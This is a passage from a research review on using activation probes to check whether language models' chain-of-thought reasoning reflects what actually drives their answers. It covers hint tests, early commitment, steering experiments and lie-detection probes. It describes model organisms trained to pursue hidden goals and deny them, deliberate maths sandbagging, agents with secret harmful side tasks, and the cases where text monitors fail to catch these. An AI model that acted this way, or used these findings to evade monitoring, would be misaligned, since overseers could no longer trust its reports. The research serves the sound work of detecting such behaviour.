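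They measured the link with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The shift in the forecast had a correlation of 0.565 with the shift in the probe, but only 0.215 with the change in the reasoning text. The 0.215 figure covers only the cases where they removed an article. The probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 84% of the time.

Removing an article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between two runs of the same prompt, but the probe's estimate still moved by an average of 0.065, and in the right direction 78.5% of the time. In matched cases where the forecast moved about as far but the reasoning changed too, the probe's estimate moved by 0.088.

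The low figure for the text is partly due to how the researchers measured it. They scored the similarity of two chains of thought by their shared words and character sequences. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" barely affects that score, so a language model comparing the two versions might have found more differences. For the misleading articles, a language model was the judge, and it found few omissions. The tested model adopted the misleading article and cited it openly on 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 12 of the 489.

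The probe and the forecast both estimate the chance that the answer is right, so it isn't very surprising that they move together. The result is still useful because it shows that the model's internal confidence can change while its wording barely does. However, the probe doesn't identify which article caused the change.

The design also can't run unchanged on a single live output, because its signal is the difference between two prompts. Suppose the probe gives a live forecast a score of 0.62. A monitor can't tell from that score whether the third article raised it from 0.50 or had no effect. To find out, the monitor would have to remove each article in turn and run the model again. Sarfati and colleagues averaged three runs per prompt, so a forecast based on ten articles would take thirty extra runs. With those runs, the monitor could compare the forecasts directly and wouldn't need the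 probe to detect that an article mattered.

The method might work with less compute if the model read each altered prompt without writing any reasoning and the monitor compared the probe's scores at the end of the prompt. Probes at that point predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.76. A separate test is needed to find out whether shifts in their scores also track the influence of a single article.

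Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid this problem by using pairs only to make the training labels. Their finished probe reads one run.

### Hidden influences on hard tasks

Google DeepMind's safety team argues that unfaithful reasoning occurs mainly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested text monitoring on tasks where the model does need written reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to sort patients into ten thyroid conditions using 22 attributes, such as age, sex and laboratory values.

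They ran each case many times with an attribute in the prompt and many times without it. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the share without it. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct diagnoses that the attribute must have influenced. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% without it, R is 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%. The true share may be higher, because the model may also use the attribute in cases it could have solved without it. A monitorable chain of thought should cite the attribute at least this often, so Bürger and colleagues divide the rate at which it does by R and cap the result at 1.

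The reasoning counted as necessary only if the model gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a factor. On a second medical task with 48 possible conditions, sex and age also had clear effects that the reasoning mostly left out.

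A weak text monitor doesn't explain this. The monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. The researchers also read ten chains of thought for each failure they had found and agreed with the monitor on every one.

The models often began by restating the whole patient record, so the judge had to distinguish using an attribute from only mentioning it. A divergence monitor needs the same distinction when it compares the stated reasoning with the internal activity. A keyword filter like Mirtaheri and Belkin's would match "female" in the restated record and count the influence as disclosed.

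Bürger and colleagues also checked whether the attribute could affect the answer without changing the reasoning. They took reasoning written without the attribute, found the point where the model had settled on an answer, and added the attribute only for the final prediction. This reproduced about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore works through the reasoning, as it did with the nudged reasoning in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

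They offer several explanations. The attribute may slightly bias many steps, or the model may reason about it internally without writing that reasoning down. The model may also use the attribute implicitly, for instance by applying different normal ranges to men and women, as a good doctor does. All the responses they counted were correct diagnoses, so a monitor that stopped every output with an unmentioned influence would stop some sound ones.

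These results weaken the claim that necessary reasoning is monitorable, but they don't refute it for elaborate misbehaviour. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to become monitorable when an influence requires many consecutive steps devoted to it. They didn't train any probes, so their experiments show that the text can leave out an influence, but not whether an activation monitor could detect it.

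### From planted hints to ordinary use

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained and tested a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint type, so each probe was trained on many examples of the kind of hint it was tested on. A deployed monitor would have to detect influences that nobody had listed in advance, such as a patient's sex or the order of the answer options. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, created an answer-order influence by placing the correct answers to the worked examples in a consistent position. The prompt contains no sentence that a monitor could identify as the hint.

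I would expect ordinary prompts to cause trouble too, though for the opposite reason.

Every example in the probes' training data contained a hint, so the probes learned to separate hinted cases from one another. Most real prompts contain no hint, and the experiment doesn't show how the probes would score them. Their false-positive rate on normal traffic is therefore unknown.

The labels are also noisy, because each comes from a single pair of runs. Bürger and colleagues point out that always picking the most probable token doesn't fix this. Adding even an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can change one token early in the reasoning, and the two runs then diverge and may reach different answers. They conclude that such comparisons can establish how often an attribute matters but can't label an individual response. A probe trained on these labels learns partly from chance differences, so its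 measured AUROC could be too low or too high. Labels based on rates take a lot of computation. Their experiments used about 5,000 hours of GPU time, on models of at most 31 billion parameters.

The models in the probe experiments have 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, but the behaviour persists in larger models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project run with an automated research system from Redwood Research, repeated the hint test on thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All of them followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged it, although the judge could see only summaries of their reasoning. Only the developers could check whether the probe results also apply to these models.

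GPT-5-nano is a weak baseline for a text monitor. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, also found it hard to calibrate a small language model to catch motivated reasoning at a low false-positive rate. Ivanova and colleagues used a much stronger monitor, GPT-5.2, to detect the influence of a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. The hint always pointed to the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed by spotting mistakes. They labelled the cases by running each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it.

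The score is roughly recall multiplied by the share of good cases that the method doesn't flag, so random guessing scores 0.25. On questions like those used for training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77, which corresponds to about 88% correct on both bad and good cases, and the probes scored between 0.60 and 0.66. On questions about everyday physical reasoning, which none of the methods had been trained on, the best probe scored 0.67, while GPT-5.2 without examples fell to 0.46.

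Much of the probe's advantage in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment may therefore come from the weakness of the text monitor it was compared with. On familiar questions, a strong monitor that reads only the text can do better than a probe. The reversal on new questions is encouraging for probes, but it comes from a single task, and the monitor's performance may have dropped partly because the threshold was chosen on the old questions.

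## Detecting an answer that was settled before the reasoning

Hint tests show what caused an answer, while early commitment concerns when the model reached it. A model may settle on B in its first sentence and then write two pages weighing A, B, C and D, and a reader would reasonably think the answer came from that weighing. Boppana and colleagues looked for early commitment in two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion).

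### Three readings of an unfinished chain of thought

They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer from the part before the cut, in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations up to the cut.
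- Forced answering ended the reasoning at the cut and made the model answer at once. The probabilities it gave to the four letters served as the prediction.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the option the model seemed to favour. Its instructions were not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no preference yet.

All three methods predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. If the first two succeed where the text monitor fails, the model has probably settled on an answer without writing it down.

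The type of probe mattered a great deal. A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted 32% of R1's MMLU answers, where guessing would get 25%. The attention probe predicted 88%, averaged over all positions. Boppana and colleagues think that a single token's activations are unlikely to hold the answer consistently at every point in a long chain. Some tokens carry it and others don't, so a probe has to find the right ones. An attention probe does this by giving each token a weight:

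weightᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

score for an option = Σᵢ weightᵢ (v·hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations at token i. Training sets q, which picks out the informative tokens, and a separate v for each option. Suppose three tokens have v·h values of −1, −1 and 2 for option B, and q·h values of 0, 0 and 3. A linear probe that reads the first or second token would give evidence against B. The attention probe gives the third token a weight of 0.91, so B's score is about 1.7.

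### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could predict many final answers from the start of the reasoning, and the text monitor matched them only later. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe was more than 90% confident in option B before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

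To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. They averaged the difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the text monitor's, and did the same for forced answering.

| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1, probe and text monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| R1, forced answering and text monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and text monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
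| GPT-OSS, forced answering and text monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that information about the answer builds up at the same rate in the text and the activations. R1's 0.417 is a difference between slopes, not the share of its reasoning that is for show. A text monitor whose accuracy stayed ten points below the probe's throughout would score zero. The monitor was also told to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which lowers its accuracy early on and widens the gap. The clear contrast between easy and hard questions appears mainly in R1, since GPT-OSS scored about half as high on the hard questions as on the easy ones.

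Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the MMLU test on smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that were trained to imitate R1. These models' final answers became readable later. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out, so early commitment could become more common as models improve.

Scalena and colleagues found early commitment on harder material too. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and kept only chains of thought for questions the model got wrong when it answered without reasoning. Even so, Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS took 43% to 68%. In their data, how early a model settled depended more on its family than on the difficulty of the task.

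The text before the settling point affected the answer. When Scalena and colleagues kept only that text and changed a fifth of the numbers in it, GPT-OSS gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed a fifth of the numbers after the settling point, it gave its original answer in 95% of runs. So a model's answer can depend on its reasoning even if the model keeps writing long after the answer is settled.

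In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine models' activations and written reasoning agreed on whether the model had reached the correct answer. At each reasoning step, they converted the activations directly into token probabilities, checked whether the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over seven sets of questions. Of the mismatches their software labelled, 58% were steps where the model had already committed to an answer and the text continued. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would do so on nearly four steps in ten.

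### Doubt in the text of a confident model

An alarm would be better justified when the text expresses doubt and the activations show none than when the text only omits how sure the model is. Boppana and colleagues therefore picked out the chains in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 chains met this standard, as did 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The text monitor then marked every step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered an earlier step.

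| Per 1,000 reasoning steps | Confident throughout | Other chains |
|---|---|---|
| R1, all changes of course | 20 | 45 |
| R1, backtracking only | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS, all changes of course | 53 | 96 |
| GPT-OSS, backtracking only | 7 | 16 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that when a model writes "wait" or changes its mind, the doubt is usually genuine. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The table supports a weaker claim, since the confident chains still had about half as many changes of course per step as the others.

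Written doubt also doesn't reliably appear near a shift in the probe's reading, as it should if it reflects a change inside the model. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration appeared in 59% of the ten-step windows that followed a shift of 20 points, and in 35% of windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond the pattern reversed, and the results changed substantially with different window sizes and thresholds. A steady probe reading next to "wait, let me check" would therefore be weak evidence that the sentence is false.

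A confident reading can also be premature. On a question about Python 3, the probe had reached 90% confidence in option B, which follows Python 2 syntax. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the two versions and switched to C, and the probe's reading switched too. A monitor that stopped R1 shortly before step 38 for pretending to deliberate would have prevented the correction.

### Early exit

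If the answer is settled long before the text ends, the software can save money by stopping the reasoning early. In Boppana and colleagues' version, called early exit, the software stops the reasoning as soon as the attention probe's confidence passes a threshold and takes the probe's predicted option as the answer. With a threshold of 95%, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, it used 33% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. GPT-OSS used 61% fewer tokens on MMLU and 26% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, and kept 95% and 98% of its accuracy, respectively.

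Early exit uses a mechanism close to the proposed monitor's. A probe reads the activations during generation, and a high score stops it. But early exit stops because the answer is ready, and it gives the user that answer. Like most existing probes, its probe doesn't compare the activations with the text, so a model that openly writes "this is clearly B" in its first sentence would trigger it too. If a planted hint made the model confident in a wrong answer, early exit would deliver that answer sooner.

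The results show that activation readings that take little compute can control generation, and they give some idea of the error rate. Scalena and colleagues trained their own probes on mathematics problems to recognise when an answer was final. On other kinds of questions, the probe for one model, Qwen3-14B, fired too early on up to 21% of chains. On a set of logic puzzles, early exit cut GPT-OSS's accuracy from 97% to 86%. The researchers warn against accepting such losses in medical, legal or safety-critical uses. They add that the later text may be useful in ways their method can't measure, such as supporting follow-up questions.

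### Readable information and information the model uses

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might find the patient's age in the activations of a model reading a medical record, even if changing the age there would leave the diagnosis the same. To establish that the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

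Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both. They gave yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and read the activations at the last token before the reasoning. Their probe was the difference between two averages:

w = (average activations before a "yes") − (average activations before a "no")

The closer a new list of activations was to the direction of w, the more likely the model was to answer "yes". AUROCs were 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible. They were only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. This is the pattern to expect if the models recalled the easy answers at once and worked out the others in the text.

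To test whether the models used w, Cox and colleagues steered them by adding αw to the activations at every generated token, where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction, towards "yes" or "no". As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. The control still had a sizeable effect in the small models. Strong steering of any kind garbles a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing changes its answer about half the time.

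The reasoning changed along with the answers. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and its new answer followed from that false claim. Others stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion. In a sample of 200 steered chains, the automated judge found 47 of the first kind, 40 of the second, and 108 with both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. Much of the steering therefore probably just damaged the reasoning.

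Cox and colleagues also concede that their steering continued while the model wrote its final answer. It may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" without changing any earlier commitment. Stopping the steering before the answer would test this.

Reasoning can still change an answer that a probe can read early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most a fifth of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But when the researchers inserted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, even though the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

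None of those five models had been trained specifically to reason. On GPT-OSS 20B, which had, the probes did worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for another kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. The study used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the first word of reasoning, linear probes predicted this decision with AUROCs above 0.9. Steering at the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A steering vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

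In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, it generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. This method also has the weakness that steering continued throughout generation. Still, the result suggests that some reasoning models lean toward one option early and then argue for it, at least for simple two-way choices.

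Researchers can also test use by damaging the text. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put an error into one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one. Their score is

100 × (preference with clean text − preference with damaged text) / |preference with clean text|

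If the preference falls from 4 to 1 when the reasoning is damaged, the score is 75, which means the model was relying on the text; a rise from 4 to 6 gives a score of −50. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.6. Gemma 2 9B answered 99% of the puzzles correctly and scored −52.5, so damaging its reasoning strengthened its preference for the right answer.

They also trained probes to read how deeply nested a string of brackets was. The probe for Gemma was right 82% of the time, but the model got none of the bracket problems right. Guessing among four kinds of bracket would do better than that, so the answer format may explain part of the failure. The activations held information the model needed for the task, but the model failed to turn it into an answer.

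According to Ye and colleagues, the text stops helping 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, later than most of the figures from Scalena and colleagues. For two of their three models on the logic puzzles, though, damaging the very last step did the most harm. The models, tasks and tests all differ, so a monitor's designer can't take a standard settling point from this work.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

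A probe trained to predict the final answer may instead be detecting the next word. When a chain of thought compares several options, it names them, and just before the model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If that option is also the final answer, a probe that detects this information can score well.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the signal for the candidate a model is about to name from the signal for its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. In each chain of thought, they took the activations at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

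The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for chance, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for chance. The first therefore beat chance by 73.2 percentage points and the second by 3.5, a gap of about 70 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with probe accuracies of 86.7% and 24.0%.

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy had dropped back to 39%. A researcher who tested the probe only one token before the mention would report a strong signal of the model's decision.

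To check that the probe could detect an answer signal, Han and colleagues added one artificially. With the signal at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 32%, so it could detect a signal of that kind. They can't rule out that the model represents its answer in a form the probe misses. It is also quite possible that Qwen had no answer yet, because these puzzles have to be worked out. In that case, the low score correctly reflects the lack of an answer, but it is little evidence about recall questions like those in MMLU.

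Han and colleagues then ran a test closer to *Reasoning Theater* and got the reverse result. They used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, MMLU questions, and an attention probe that read the whole chain up to each point. They again looked only at points where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. Over 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23 points.

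Two further checks make this good evidence for early commitment. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above its baseline before the text mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it wasn't solving the questions itself. The researchers ran these checks after seeing the main result.

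The two experiments used different models, questions, positions and probes, so the reason they disagree remains unclear. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of their probes failed to train. They conclude that the two findings can both hold, and that even a probe that predicts the final answer well doesn't show when the model committed to it.

They also tried to test directly whether the model used these activations to reach its answer. When they replaced the activations from before one candidate's name with the activations from before another's, the model wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. This test was exploratory, and a separate attempt at steering failed its preliminary check.

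Developers of a monitor should train a second probe to predict which option will be mentioned next, and trust the answer probe only where it does well despite that signal. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds three checks: whether the model would currently give the answer the probe predicts, whether that preference lasts through later steps, and whether intervening on it changes the outcome. Forced answering covers the first two, but the model has to produce an extra answer at every check.

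### Early commitment as grounds for stopping

Early commitment would be a poor reason to stop an output, even if a monitor could detect it perfectly. A model may settle on an answer immediately because it recalls a fact or because it copies a planted answer, and the timing doesn't distinguish the two. R1 was confident throughout on 41% of its MMLU chains, so a monitor that blocked all of these would withhold a large share of ordinary, harmless answers, which few developers would accept. The early-exit results suggest that most such answers are as good as the ones the model gives after full reasoning.

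The extra text needn't be deceptive either. Boppana and colleagues say that by "performative" they don't mean the model is deceiving anyone. Training rewards correct answers, and a model that is already confident can still gain a little accuracy by checking its work. That training doesn't require the model to report its confidence while it reasons.

Early commitment is more useful alongside other evidence. If a model settles on the option a hint favours before writing any argument, and the text never mentions the hint, the timing supports a probe's finding that the model relied on the hint. Early commitment also matters when people rely on the deliberation itself. For example, a doctor who reads that a model weighed three diagnoses may take this as a sign that it considered each one seriously. Withholding the diagnosis would still be an odd response, since it may well be correct. The software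 could instead label the reasoning as probably written after the answer was settled, or leave out the part that had no effect on the answer.

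## Detecting falsehoods and harmful behaviour that the text does not show

Stopping a model is easier to justify when it is about to tell the user something it believes to be false, or to give harmful help after reasoning that looks safe. The case is weaker when a model has settled on an answer early, because that answer may still be correct. Researchers have built probes to detect both falsehoods and harmful help, and most of the work on falsehoods discussed here comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues.

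### What counts as a knowing falsehood

A knowing falsehood is a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia but tells a user that it is Canberra, that true statement is a knowing falsehood. A misleading answer made up of true statements doesn't count, so leaving out a hint doesn't either.

The definition needs a way to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

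- The conversation contains clear evidence of the fact, for instance a tool result showing that a test failed, which the model then reports as passed.
- The model gives one answer when nothing pushes it either way, and another when it is under pressure.
- The model could only have done well in training by absorbing the fact. This covers a hidden goal that researchers have trained into it.

Any reader can label the falsehood in the first kind of evidence from the transcript alone. The other two kinds require more information, because the same sentence could be a lie from one model and true from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely on falsehoods that a reader can check, then tested whether the probes also detect those that a reader can't.

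### The training data and the follow-up question

The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts. About three quarters start from an existing conversation in which the assistant was honest or deceptive. The researchers added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply.

| Original answer | Reply | Is the reply a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
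| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

If the four rows are equally common, a probe that detects only the word "Yes" or only a deceptive original answer is right half the time. A probe has to combine the two signals to do better. Most of the other transcripts come from models that lied in games, on instruction, under pressure, or while playing a disreputable character. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

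To check a new answer, the software adds the follow-up question to the conversation and writes the reply itself, once as "Yes." and once as "No." The model generates nothing at this point. It only processes the added text while the probe reads its activations. For the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the result is

score = probe's score with "Yes." − probe's score with "No."

Subtracting one reading from the other removes anything that affects both equally. For example, a conversation about fraud might raise the probe's score whichever reply follows, and that rise cancels out.

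The most complex of the four probes, the axial probe, is a small transformer with about 7 to 8 million parameters. It reads six layers of the main model at every token of the follow-up question and reply. These readings form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. In each round, the probe compares every cell with the cells for earlier tokens in the same layer, then with the cells for other layers at the same token. For 20 tokens and six layers, this takes 6 × 20² + 20 × 6² = 3,120 comparisons per round, whereas comparing all 120 cells with one another would take 14,400. Longer inputs need other designs. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with an average of 0.925 for linear probes that each read one layer at one token.

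### The same denial from two models

The most important test used the two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. The researchers removed the reasoning from both sets of transcripts, so a text monitor would have no way to tell them apart. The axial probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials, with an AUROC of 0.995.

These models are called model organisms, meaning that researchers deliberately trained a flaw into them. All eight in the study are versions of Qwen3.6-27B, and each was trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one of them so that the truth of its denial depends on one line in the system prompt. The model steers its answers about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, if that line marks the user as an enterprise customer, and behaves normally if it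 marks the user as a free customer. On new questions about chips, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and never to free customers.

The model said no when enterprise and free customers asked whether it was supposed to work a company's name into its advice. The probe scored the enterprise denial +7.5 and the free one −14.3. Across all the enterprise tests, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. It flagged only 2% of the denials when free customers asked about the same goal. This comparison is a good control because a probe that reacted only to questions about chip companies would have flagged the denials to both groups.

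Bird Labs was also the easiest of the eight cases. The table shows how many lies the axial probe caught in each case when it flagged at most 2% of the honest denials. It also gives results for a simpler method, self-report, in which the software asks the follow-up question and compares the model's probabilities of replying "No" and "Yes".

| Hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
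|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Gets maths wrong on purpose in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

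The median is 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report. Self-report needs only the model's output probabilities, with no training data or access to activations. In these tests, much of the benefit may therefore come from asking the question, with the probe adding little on average.

The probe may have failed on the mathematics model because it detects knowing falsehoods, and the model may not have recognised its false statements as false. In its reasoning, the model tended to write that it was "trained to underperform", not that it does underperform. When the researchers put one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming.

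The way the researchers chose the lies is a bigger problem for a monitor of reasoning. They kept a lie only if a separate text monitor found the hidden goal in the model's reasoning, so a text monitor with access to that reasoning would have caught every one of these lies. They then removed the reasoning before applying the probe. In the Bird Labs example, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to steer users towards the company and must not reveal it, and only its answer was false.

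The test shows that activations can reveal a lie that isn't apparent from the visible answer, which would be useful if the reasoning were missing or no longer readable. It doesn't show that this works when the lie isn't apparent from the reasoning either, because the probe checks only the answer and only 5.5% of the training transcripts contain reasoning. A developer could try a follow-up question such as "Did your reasoning mention everything that influenced your answer?", but this would need its own training examples and tests.

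### Falsehoods about hints, politics and actions

Another of their experiments is closer to the hint test. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. This makes the labels depend much less on chance than a single pair of runs would. They then added a note saying the answer key marked a certain option, and kept responses that followed the note without mentioning it outside the reasoning. The follow-up question was "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" A "Yes" is true if the key agreed with the model's own answer and false if the key changed it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested the same distinction between aligned and motivated answers, but this experiment used models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

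The axial probe's threshold was set on other data to flag 5% of honest replies. On the larger models, the probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and 0% to 7% of the honest replies. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it flagged far too many honest replies.

These are the best results so far for detecting the influence of a hint in large models, but they have some of the same weaknesses as the hidden-goal tests. Self-report also scored close to the maximum on most of the larger models, and the reasoning the researchers removed often discussed the answer key openly. A text monitor that knows the subject could probably do well too. A model that gives the same answer ten times in a row is usually right, so an answer changed by the key is usually wrong.

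The probes also separated Chinese models' honest answers about politically sensitive topics from their deceptive ones, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so the probes may have partly detected the topic.

For agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark. On the BashArena benchmark, one of the probes scored between 0.972 and 0.991, depending on the agent. The strongest text monitors scored 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and between 0.967 and 0.978 on BashArena, but they were given only the agents' actions, not their reasoning. These scores measure detection on finished transcripts, and the researchers didn't use the probes to stop any agent.

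### Predicting a harmful answer from the reasoning

A harmful answer can be entirely true. A model may explain how to smuggle drugs without stating anything it represents internally as false, so a probe for falsehoods would not flag the explanation. The linear probe from Chan and colleagues instead predicts whether the model will comply with a harmful request.

After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, compressed them to 50 numbers and trained the probe on these. With 100 labelled examples, the probe did better than GPT-4.1 given the same examples in its prompt. It also did better than seven computer science graduate students, who read 60 chains of thought and predicted what the model would do. The students who were given the labelled examples to study had an average F1 score of 52, while those who hadn't seen them averaged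 57.

The students' comments help explain why the text misled them. Some had relied on the length of the reasoning or on words like "illegal", and found that neither was consistently linked to the outcome. After reasoning that flagged a request as harmful, the model might refuse or give full instructions. Chan and colleagues also ran classifiers for harmful content over the reasoning, which assumes that harmful reasoning leads to a harmful answer. In the main tests, the classifiers scored only about 50. The reasoning sometimes looked safe before a harmful answer or harmful before a refusal.

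To find out how early a monitor could act, researchers used a probe on the first part of a long chain of thought to predict the answer the model would give many sentences later. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probe predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 score of 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the score was only 35 to 40.

Chan and colleagues tried two ways of training the probe to predict whether the model's later answer would be safe. One used the safety of that later answer as the training label. The other used the safety of the answer the model would give if it stopped reasoning at once. Surprisingly, the probe trained on the immediate answers predicted the later ones better, which they take as a sign that the outcome is often largely settled early. Even so, an F1 score of 60 means many mistakes, and a developer who used the probe to stop outputs would have to tolerate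 them.

The probe's lead over text-based methods also shrinks with other models and measures. On two models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, the probe still had the highest F1 scores. But on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, a text classifier beat the probe 61 to 54 on one model and tied it at 53 on the other.

All these scores combine cases where the text contradicts the outcome with cases where it doesn't. A probe could get the same scores by doing very well when the reasoning is openly harmful and poorly when the reasoning looks safe, which is when a second source of evidence would be most useful.

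### A running score and the cases it misses

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, did report those cases separately. They tested seven open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and computed a probe score at every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

A score based only on the current token was too erratic to follow. It moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore had the probe keep a record of what it had seen. At each token, a small network φ turns the activations h into a list of features. For each feature, the software keeps the highest value reached so far:

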